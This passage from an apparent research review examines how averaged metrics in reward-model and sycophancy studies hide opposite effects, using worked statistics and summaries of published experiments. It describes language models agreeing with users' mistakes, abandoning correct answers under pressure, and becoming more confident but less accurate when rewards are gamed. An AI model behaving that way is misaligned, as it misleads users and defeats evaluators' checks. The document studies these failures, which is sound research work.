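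Noise also matters when comparing models by category. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) examined pairs of language models with similar overall accuracy. The median overall gap was 1.24 percentage points. When the researchers averaged each pair's absolute gaps across categories, the median was 4.5 to 5.0 points, depending on how they divided the questions. They conclude that similar totals hide different strengths. That may be right, but the comparison needs a baseline for noise. If two models both have a true accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, their average absolute gap on categories of 100 questions would be about 5 points by chance alone.

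### Simpson's paradox and suppression

Two statistical phenomena resemble cancellation. In Simpson's paradox, an association that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose that on cooking prompts, warm answers average 4.2 points and cool ones 4.0, and that on tax prompts, warm answers average 1.2 and cool ones 1.0. If 10% of the warm answers and 90% of the cool ones are about cooking, the overall averages are 1.5 for warm and 3.7 for cool. Warmth adds 0.2 points on both topics but appears to lower the score by 2.2 points overall, because most warm answers are about tax, where scores are lower.

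In suppression, a predictor looks weak in a regression until the researcher adds another predictor that was masking it. Suppose hedging has a correlation of zero with reward, while length has a correlation of 0.5 with both reward and hedging. In a regression on both, the standardised coefficient for hedging is

(0 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = −0.33.

The simple correlation hides the penalty, as in the earlier example where the extra length of hedged answers offset it.

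In *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) call all three effects the "reversal paradox", in which controlling for another variable reverses, weakens or strengthens an association. In *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither*, Nickerson and Brown (2019) agree about Simpson's paradox and suppression but exclude Lord's paradox, a related puzzle about adjusting for starting values. Gilthorpe and Tu (2020), in their *Response to* Nickerson and Brown, accept that the analysis of Lord's paradox can differ but argue that all three raise the same question of whether an adjustment is valid.

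Arah (2008) stresses in *The role of causal reasoning in understanding Simpson's paradox, Lord's paradox* that statistics alone can't determine whether the adjusted or unadjusted figure is correct. That depends on what causes what, as in the earlier comparison of warm answers, which happen to be longer, with detailed answers, which have to be longer.

Effects can cancel in an index even if the researcher has estimated all four correctly, because the cancellation comes from averaging them, not from a missing control variable. The signs of the effects help distinguish this problem from Simpson's paradox, in which the pooled difference can be negative although the effect is positive in every group. An average with positive weights always lies between the smallest and largest values in it, so it can be near zero only if some effects are negative or all of them are small. Comparing responses within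 a prompt prevents reversals caused by a different mix of prompts, but a positive effect on some prompts can still cancel a negative effect on others.

Suppression is closer to a bundled edit, since in both cases the measured difference combines the effects of several attributes. Regression can separate the effects of attributes that are correlated in existing text, as long as they don't always occur together. It can't do so if every edit adds one warm phrase and removes two details, just as it couldn't separate the effect of the pronouns from that of their length.

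## Studies in which an average hid opposite effects

The audit with four cancelling effects used invented figures, but the same problem occurs in published studies. Some show true reversals, with one component clearly above zero and another clearly below it. In others, the effects share a sign but differ greatly in size, or the apparent reversal is small enough to be noise.

### Retraining against five attributes

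Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases they had found in four reward models. For each attribute, they took training pairs in which neither response had it and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, which stayed labeled as rejected. Training on such pairs teaches a reward model to score the attribute lower. Averaged over the five attributes, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% of pairs to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The average alone does not show whether disagreement fell for every attribute.

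| Attribute | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval | Change in skew rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 | −29.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 | −25.8 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 | −15.2 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 | −7.9 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 | −10.0 |

After retraining, the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure (the use of lists) and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Retraining lowered the skew rate, which is how often the models favoured an attribute, for all five attributes. This reduced disagreement where the models had favoured an attribute more often than people did. But they had already favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers slightly less often, so lowering those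 rates increased disagreement.

The explanation is plausible, but the increases are uncertain. The structure test had 95 usable pairs, so 4.7 points is only four or five pairs per model. The intervals for structure, sycophancy and length all include zero. These intervals assume separate samples before and after retraining, but the models scored the same pairs both times, so a paired analysis might be more precise. Retraining clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. Noise could explain the other three changes, including both apparent reversals.

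Even taken at face value, the two increases didn't hide much. Without them, the average improvement would have been 8.7 points instead of 7.0.

The bigger problem is that the 32.5% average combines results from five versions, so it doesn't describe any one reward model. The researchers retrained each model separately against each attribute, which also means the increase for structure can't be a side effect of training against jargon. When they trained a single version against three attributes together, disagreement fell by 3.6 points for length, 15.1 for jargon and 17.9 for vagueness.

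### Easy and hard items

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report a much clearer reversal in *Patterning in Practice*. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. An item is easy if the correct answer has the richer style, hard if the incorrect answer has it, and normal if the styles match. A reward model that relies on style will do well on easy items and badly on hard ones.

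Wang and colleagues tested whether adjusting for length alone could correct this. They gave less weight to training pairs in which the chosen response was longer and more weight to pairs in which the rejected response was longer.

| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% |
| Reweighted by length | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% |

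Reweighting turned the reward model's bias towards longer, formatted answers into a bias towards shorter, plainer ones. Accuracy fell by 41 points on easy items and rose by 30 on hard ones, so the average fell by only about 5 points, which made the effect look modest. The ordinary model was 46 points more accurate on easy items than on hard ones, and the reweighted model was 26 points less accurate.

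These changes come from a single training run, but they are far too large to be noise. The researchers repeated training five times in the main experiments, and the standard deviation of overall accuracy on each type of item was about 3 points or less.

The result doesn't show that reweighting by length has to overshoot, because Wang and colleagues didn't tune this baseline and its formula penalized length heavily. If the length difference between a pair's chosen and rejected responses was one standard deviation above average, the pair got a weight of about −1.5. The study's method handles negative weights by swapping the chosen and rejected labels, so the reweighted data probably taught the reward model that many good, long answers were worse than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a different strength might give a better balance.

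Retraining with their own method, patterning, had opposite effects on easy and hard items that almost cancelled out in the average. Patterning estimates how giving each training pair more weight would affect performance on easy, normal and hard items, then chooses weights that should make the model worse on easy items and better on hard ones. Over five runs, average accuracy changed by −0.4 points (standard error 0.4), while accuracy fell by 14.0 points on easy items (standard error 1.4) and rose by 14.2 on hard ones (standard error 1.2).

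In this case the researchers wanted opposite effects on easy and hard items. A preference for rich style gives the right answer on easy items, so removing it should lower accuracy on those and raise it on hard ones. The gap in accuracy between easy and hard items is a better measure of the bias, and it shrank from 45 points to 17.

Some of the loss on easy items was harmful, however. Accuracy on easy items hardly changed for code, but it fell by 44 points for harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these questions is a full answer, and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually short. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 similar training pairs in which people had chosen a long answer over a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the weight of these pairs or swapped their labels. Restoring their normal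 weight cut the loss from 44 points to 13 and kept the overall gain on hard items.

### Prompts that favour agreement and prompts that favour correction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found that reward models scored agreement with a user's mistake higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. They added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the responses endorsing the mistake had the higher mean reward.

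Their theory connects this gap to training. Let p be the share of a language model's responses to a prompt that agree with the user, and let Δ be the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. When training pressure β is light, the share of agreeing responses changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × Δ.

Agreement rises if Δ is positive and falls if it is negative. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, so training has the most effect when the model is about equally likely to do either.

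As an invented example, suppose p is the same for every prompt, and Δ is +0.65 on 35% of prompts and −0.35 on the other 65%. The mean of Δ is 0.35 × 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.35 = 0. Training would leave the average rate of agreement unchanged but make the model more sycophantic on the 35% of prompts where Δ is positive. If the positive gaps were any larger, agreement would rise on average even though the reward is higher for correction on most prompts.

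Shapira and colleagues tested the predicted directions with best-of-N sampling. They divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and had a language model write N new responses to each. As N grew, the highest-scoring response agreed with the user's mistake more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. The test isn't fully independent, because reward scores determined both how the prompts were divided and which responses were selected. But the gaps came from responses that a different language model wrote under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, so the result shows that the gaps also predict what happens with ordinary responses.

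Across all prompts, a language model trained by reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from. Results for separate groups of prompts suggest that the reward encourages sycophancy on a minority of prompts and discourages it on the rest, although the average alone suggests that it encourages sycophancy in general.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. For each prompt, they derive a penalty just large enough to keep agreement from rising, or zero if none is needed. Because setting the penalty prompt by prompt would be impractical, they also derive a single penalty for all prompts. This penalty only keeps average agreement from rising, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls enough on others.

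The reward gap for one prompt is also an average, and strong selection can have the opposite effect from the one the gap suggests. Suppose, in another invented example, that half of a model's responses correct the user and score 0.5. The other half agree with the user, and 95% of these score 0 while 5% score 3, for a mean of 0.15. The mean gap is −0.35, which favours correction. With N = 4, the winning response agrees with the user only about 15% of the time, down from 50% without selection. With N = 64, the sample usually includes a response that scores 3, and the winner agrees about 80% of the time. Shapira and colleagues warn that a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse the effect of training in this way.

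### A diluted average in a language model

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied language models that answer questions, not reward models. Their main result is that most of the effects have the same sign but many small ones lower the average, rather than opposite effects canceling out.

Researchers asked models to judge 240 short moral scenarios, then replayed each conversation with an added line in which the user stated the opposite opinion. They measured how much more often the model changed its verdict than in an identical replay without that line. They also asked for each verdict 21 times beforehand to see how settled it was.

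For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, the average effect was 25.5 percentage points. The effect was 91.7 points (95% interval 78.3 to 100) on the ten scenarios where the model's verdicts were most divided, and 17.5 points on scenarios where all 21 verdicts agreed. The average therefore greatly understates how easily a user can sway the model when its verdicts are divided. The ten divided scenarios contribute only 3.8 points to the average (91.7 × 10/240), so adding more clear-cut scenarios to the test would make the model look less sycophantic.

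Averaging over different kinds of pressure can similarly hide differences between models. A user's contrary opinion moved OpenAI's GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, but a mild challenge that named no alternative moved it by only 4.7. For Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. The two models' averages, 21.4 and 17.4, look similar, although GPT-5 mini responds mainly to opinions and Haiku 4.5 responds more to challenges. All four effects are positive, so they differ in size but not direction.

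Huang and Zhang found opposite effects in two models on arithmetic problems, where changing an answer can correct it or introduce a mistake. When the user stated a contrary opinion, Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 points more often than correct ones, while Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. The intervals for both differences exclude zero. Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the calculation before changing its answer, whereas Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without visible working.

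A count of changed answers combines these two behaviours. If a model corrects 20 wrong answers and abandons 20 correct ones, it has changed 40 answers, but its accuracy stays the same. The count makes the model look very easily swayed, while the change in accuracy makes it look unaffected by pressure. Reporting corrections and abandoned correct answers separately avoids both mistakes.

### Judges with opposite preferences

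Opposite effects can also come from the people or models doing the judging. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) built language models to suit different tastes by combining the parameters of models that had each been trained on one reward. They inferred the mixing weights from a judge's choices between pairs of outputs. Most of the judges were "personas", LLMs prompted to have particular preferences. In six pairs of personas, both members judged radiology summaries, image captions or stories from the two models built for them, and every persona preferred its own model.

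Suppose the first persona prefers model A in a share p of comparisons, and the second prefers model B in a share q. If both judge equally often, model A's pooled win rate is

(p + 1 − q) / 2.

As with the annotators who disagreed about hedging, equally strong opposite preferences give a pooled rate of 50%. If one persona prefers model A 95% of the time and the other prefers model B 75% of the time, the pooled rate for A is 60%, which makes A look slightly better and hides the disagreement. In general, when each persona prefers its own model, the pooled rate can fall anywhere from 25% to 75%.

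This is a true reversal, but Shen and colleagues set out to produce one. They chose which personas to compare, and each persona both made the choices used to build its model and later judged the results on new inputs. The experiment is good evidence that their method follows a judge's preferences, but it doesn't show much about how often real annotators disagree this strongly. The preference also reversed when one of the researchers judged outputs by following two of the persona descriptions in turn, but this was still one person playing two roles.

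In a further experiment, Shen and colleagues used personas with explicit scoring rules for stories and gradually shifted the choices used to build a model from literary taste towards genre fiction. As the choices shifted, the resulting models won less often against an equally weighted combination when the literary persona judged them, and generally won more often when the genre persona did. Averaging the two judges' verdicts would cancel at least part of both trends.

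### Pooled votes from real people

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers a much larger group of human judges in the United Kingdom and the United States, who cast 50,769 decisive votes up to June 2026. Participants talk to two anonymous language models, compare them on four dimensions, and pick an overall winner. Prolific, which recruits participants for online research, ran the project and analysed the data itself, so its conclusions need independent confirmation.

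In the pooled votes, an increase of one standard deviation in a response's relative sycophancy, as rated by a language model, multiplied its odds of winning by 1.33, which would raise an even chance to 57%. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, the multiplier fell to 1.12 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15), which would raise an even chance to 53%. The pooled figure therefore overstates the reward for sycophancy, but the effect is positive both before and after the adjustment.

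Prolific attributes about 60% of the pooled effect to weak models that happen to be sycophantic. That explanation seems backwards, though the adjustment itself may still be sound. If weak models were more sycophantic, they would lose more often, and pooling would make sycophancy look less rewarding than it is. For pooling to inflate the effect, stronger models would normally have to score higher on sycophancy.

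Some individual votes also contain opposite judgments. In about 17% of decisive votes, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one of the four dimensions. A win rate counts these votes the same as votes in which one model was better on every dimension. Still, one underlying factor explains 65% of the variation in the ratings, so the overall choice is a reasonable summary of much of what participants recorded.

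In the most frequently compared pairs of models, one model's win rate against the other differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between groups of votes with different rating patterns. A difference that large reverses the preference only if the win rate crosses 50%, as it would in a change from 65% to 35% but not from 90% to 60%. Prolific defines the patterns by how the ratings on each dimension relate to the overall choice, so they describe votes already cast and can't predict which model a person will prefer.

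Rankings also differed by country. DeepSeek's models and Qwen's flagship ranked three to four places higher in the United States on average, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models ranked three to four places higher in the United Kingdom. Prolific considers this difference systematic but reports no uncertainty intervals for it. It also describes neighbouring models in the middle of the leaderboard as nearly evenly matched, so noise or a very small difference in votes could move a model several places.

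## When a single score is the right summary

An average can hide opposite effects and still be the right number to report. The argument for composites is that reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so a developer who measures several attributes usually has to combine them. Training then makes the whole response more or less likely. On this view, the net effect of all the attributes is the quantity to measure, and listing their effects separately adds detail that training doesn't use. Averaging several measurements also reduces noise.

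Developers who score separate aspects of quality normally have to combine those scores into one reward before updating the model. This is true even if they follow the advice of Gehrmann (2025), who holds in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that no single number can represent the value of a generated text, and favours scoring the aspects separately.

The claim about the net push is correct for finished responses. Suppose that warmth adds 0.5 points to the reward and hedging subtracts 0.5 (these figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented). When a best-of-N system chooses between a warm, hedged answer and one with neither attribute, the reward margin is zero, as the composite predicts. The composite is also enough for a developer comparing two fixed templates, one of which adds both a friendly opening and a disclaimer, because the two attributes come together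 and only their sum matters.

A language model in training isn't limited to that package. It can write a warm answer without the hedge.

### Effects of +0.5 and −0.5 in training

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use the standard formula for the ideal end point of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

share after training ∝ starting share × exp(reward / β),

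where β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β allows larger changes. If the starting model writes all four combinations of warmth and hedging equally often and β is 0.25, the result is:

| Response | Reward | Starting share | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, not hedged | +0.5 | 25% | 77.6% |
| Warm and hedged | 0 | 25% | 10.5% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% | 10.5% |
| Hedged, not warm | −0.5 | 25% | 1.4% |

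Warm answers rise from 50% to 88% of the total, and hedged answers fall from 50% to 12%. The two effects sum to zero, even though training has greatly changed the model's style. Averaging the two percentages after training would also hide the change, because their mean is still 50%.

The composite does better if the two attributes rarely appear separately. Suppose the starting model writes both attributes 45% of the time, neither 45% of the time, and each one alone 5% of the time. With β at 0.25, warm answers without a hedge rise from 5% to 29%. With β at 0.1, they reach 89%. Strong training makes the high-reward combination common even if it was rare at the start. The zero would be an accurate forecast only if the starting model never wrote a warm, unhedged answer, and language models give some probability to almost any text.

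A net effect is the right summary of what training will encourage when a writer can't change the attributes separately. The worked example about compound interest met that condition because including it necessarily added length. Warmth and hedging don't meet it, since a writer can change one without changing the other.

### Measuring one trait several times

Whether averaging is a good way to reduce noise depends on what the averaged items have in common. Fein and colleagues tested hedging with a single phrase, so their result may partly reflect that wording. A researcher could instead test ten phrases. If each phrase's effect equals the general effect of hedging plus its own deviation, and the deviations have a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of the ten has a standard error of about 0.2/√10 = 0.06. This average is useful because all ten phrases are attempts to measure the same effect.

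The same reasoning supports rating scales with several questions. If any two questions about warmth correlate at ρ, the reliability of the mean of k such questions is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, one question has a reliability of 0.5 and the mean of four has a reliability of 0.8.

Averaging also shrank the standard error in the invented audit of warmth, specificity, hedging and correcting the user, but the four effects had no common trait for their mean to estimate, so the result depended on which ones were included. The mean of all four was zero, but it would be +0.12 without hedging and −0.13 without warmth. If all the items were good questions about warmth, replacing one with another should not change the mean this much.

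Items that correlate may not measure the same trait. Detail and length go together in most text, so an index combining them would appear reliable. But a model in training can raise the index by adding words without adding detail. Gehrmann connects this kind of failure with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

### Correcting one bias and shifting another

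After measuring attributes separately, a developer might naturally try to correct each unwanted preference separately. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can push a language model towards a different flaw. They call this failure reward bias substitution.

They compare a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether true quality changed and whether the correction also shifted another spurious attribute, meaning one that doesn't affect true quality when the other attributes are held fixed.

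| True quality | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | Silent non-op | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

A separate label, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers corrections whose outcome depends on which dataset the developer used to estimate them. In real studies the changes are never exactly zero, so Lamparth and colleagues allow a tolerance based on the noise.

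Contaminated success is the easiest outcome to miss because a net gain in quality can hide a smaller loss. If a length correction makes answers much more concise but slightly more flattering, overall quality may still rise, and nobody will look for the added flattery.

To produce a substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a Skywork reward model and a length penalty. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and repeated each setting four times. Compared with no penalty, the largest penalty shortened the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence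 than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice questions would have called the correction a success.

The runs without a penalty kept accuracy and confidence at the starting model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes in both. It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen, and short answers may leave less room to work something out. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes words. Their definition of harmful substitution fits either explanation, since it requires only a drop in quality and a shift in another spurious attribute. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it shows that harmful substitution can happen but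 not how often.

### Length and two kinds of sycophancy

Whether a length penalty encourages sycophancy depends on how sycophancy is defined. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the author were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt, probably because explaining what someone did wrong takes more words than agreeing. When the researchers instead asked the models for a separate yes-or-no verdict, the association with length was only −15.0 characters, and its interval just included zero.

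Praise can have the opposite relationship with length because compliments add words, as they did in Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophantic edit. A length penalty could therefore reduce compliments and increase endorsement, so an index combining the two might not change. This is only a possibility, and in the training run with the length penalty, the rate at which the model gave way to a user didn't change significantly.

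### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers usually check a corrected reward model by scoring a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no calculation on such scores can reliably distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. Ranking accuracy, win rates on fixed pairs and correlations with length all have this limitation. The result holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every test response.

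The proof changes only the starting model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same. A small example based on the paper's formulas shows why changing the starting model is enough. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each unit of length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy matters for true quality. In the starting model's responses, each attribute is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, removing the reward for length lowers the trained model's average length by one unit. It also changes the average of any other attribute by the negative of that attribute's correlation with length in the starting model's responses.

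| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Harmful substitution occurs here when the starting model's longer answers are more accurate and less confident, because discouraging length then makes its answers less accurate and more confident. The test set contains no information about which starting model the developer will use, so every score on it is the same in all four rows.

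The result applies to single responses rather than whole conversations, and it assumes that training reaches the ideal end point in the formula above. It shows only that such starting models exist, so a good test score may still be a useful guide in a particular case. Most importantly, the test responses must come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they came from the starting model, changing that model would change the test data too, and an evaluator could in principle predict the trained model's behaviour by weighting each response by exp(reward / β). However, strong training may favour responses too rare to appear in the sample.

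By a companion theorem, the evaluator can identify the outcome by measuring quality and the other spurious attributes in the trained models. This is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The evaluator needs a measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious attributes. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that an attribute missing from the list could still shift, and that their method can miss changes that leave an average unchanged. A model that became more sycophantic on half of its prompts and less so on the other half could therefore pass.

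### What evaluators should report

Lamparth and colleagues ask anyone who claims to have corrected a bias to test the new reward model with best-of-N selection or a short training run. The results should show the change in true quality and in every other suspected attribute, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also show the scale of the rewards before and after the correction, because doubling every reward has the same effect on training as halving β. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the test with at least two starting models from different families.

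In a survey of 30 published correction methods, none had enough evidence to show that its mitigation succeeded. Twelve were reported to improve quality in trained models, but without full tracking of the other attributes, and five lowered quality in at least one setting.

Two of those five failures came from the researchers' own re-evaluation, which included Huang and colleagues' length curve. When the researchers used the corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers, accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 3.6 points for one model. Length-controlled win rates on general instructions fell for two models and rose for two others. The curve had nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward, so all of these cases would count as successes by that measure.

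### A reward model with 19 attribute scores

Some reward models are composites by design. ArmoRM, one of the public models that Reber and colleagues tested, gives each response 19 scores with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate reads the prompt and assigns a weight to each score, and the reward is the weighted sum. Two responses to the same prompt share the same weights, so their reward margin is

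margin = w1(x)d1 + w2(x)d2 + … + w19(x)d19,

where wj(x) is the weight of attribute j for prompt x, and dj is the difference between the two responses on that attribute.

Suppose response A scores 0.3 higher than response B on helpfulness and 0.5 lower on safety. For a question about sorting a list, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, for a margin of 0.27 − 0.05 = +0.22. For a question about mixing medicines, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 would give a margin of 0.09 − 0.35 = −0.26. This composite is sensible because the importance of safety depends on the question. It also keeps the separate attribute scores, so a researcher who finds a margin near zero can look up which attributes favored each response.

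That breakdown is only useful if each score measures the attribute it is named after. An informal audit from 2026 gives mixed and provisional evidence. On 800 pairs from Anthropic's preference dataset, the helpfulness score was higher for the response people had chosen in only 43% of pairs, and the verbosity score in 39%. The auditor then built pairs from HelpSteer2 in which human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, differed by at least 2 points on one attribute and by no more than 1 on the others. ArmoRM's score for that attribute was higher for the higher-rated response in 95% of pairs for verbosity, 86% for complexity, 67% for helpfulness and coherence, and about 65% for correctness.

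A perfect measure of verbosity would agree with people's choices only as often as people chose the wordier response, so the low figure for verbosity in the Anthropic data is not evidence that the label is wrong. The result for helpfulness is more worrying, but annotators chose some of those responses for being harmless, and a refusal can be harmless without being helpful. The HelpSteer2 pairs are a fairer test, and they support the verbosity label strongly and the helpfulness label modestly.

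The single-attribute tests have limits too. The figure for complexity comes from only 35 pairs, and the paired responses could differ by up to one point on every other attribute, which leaves plenty of room for confounding. The auditor selected existing responses instead of editing one attribute at a time, and tested the individual scores but not the gate's weights. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 across 1,600 responses, so a researcher can't say with much confidence that a response gained reward for being helpful rather than for being correct.

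### Means, minimums and profiles

An arithmetic mean lets a high score on one attribute make up for a low score on another. It is suitable for repeated measurements of one trait, or for different attributes if the developer would accept that trade-off. Other rules for combining scores limit how much one attribute can make up for another.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, used a harmonic mean to train a language model to reply with more empathy. An LLM judge scored how well the model understood the user's feelings, how well its reply expressed that understanding, and how the user would probably receive it. With each score between 0 and 1, the reward was

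3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception).

A low score makes its fraction large and pulls the result down, so a model can't earn much by sounding warm while misreading the user. These invented replies show how the choice of rule changes the ranking:

| Reply | Understanding | Expression | Reception | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
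| B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Reply B scores higher than A on the arithmetic mean but lower on the harmonic mean and the minimum. Reply C scores higher than A on both means and lower only on the minimum. The harmonic mean also directs training towards the weakest score. Raising B's reception from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.12 to its reward, while raising its expression from 0.8 to 0.9 adds less than 0.01. The arithmetic mean would reward both improvements equally.

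Wang and colleagues kept general quality out of the harmonic mean and deducted up to 0.5 points for faults such as repetition and flattery. Removing that penalty raised the trained model's warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered its practical emotional intelligence from 13.4 to 12.5. Training with the full reward raised the model's overall score on an emotional intelligence benchmark from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Training without the expression score still gave 66.2, so that score seems to add little to the other two. These comparisons test which scores to include, not whether a harmonic mean works better than an arithmetic one.

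The harmonic mean works only for positive scores, so it can't summarise audit effects, which can be negative. For effects of +0.5 and −0.5, the reciprocals add up to zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

The minimum suits requirements that a response must meet separately, such as being both accurate and safe. A medical answer with a dangerous error shouldn't pass just because it is clear and polite. But noise pulls the minimum down, because the lowest of several scores is often the one with the most negative error. If four attributes have no effect and each estimate has a standard error of 0.07, the lowest estimate will average about −0.07. When effects are signed, the minimum, like the mean, also depends on which direction of each attribute is coded as positive.

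Reporting each attribute's effect separately helps predict what training will change, because a language model can respond to each effect separately. However, separate effects don't always show which reward model is better. The choice is easy when one reward model is at least as good as another on every attribute and better on some, but if one overvalues length and the other overvalues agreement, a developer has to decide which fault matters more for their assistant.
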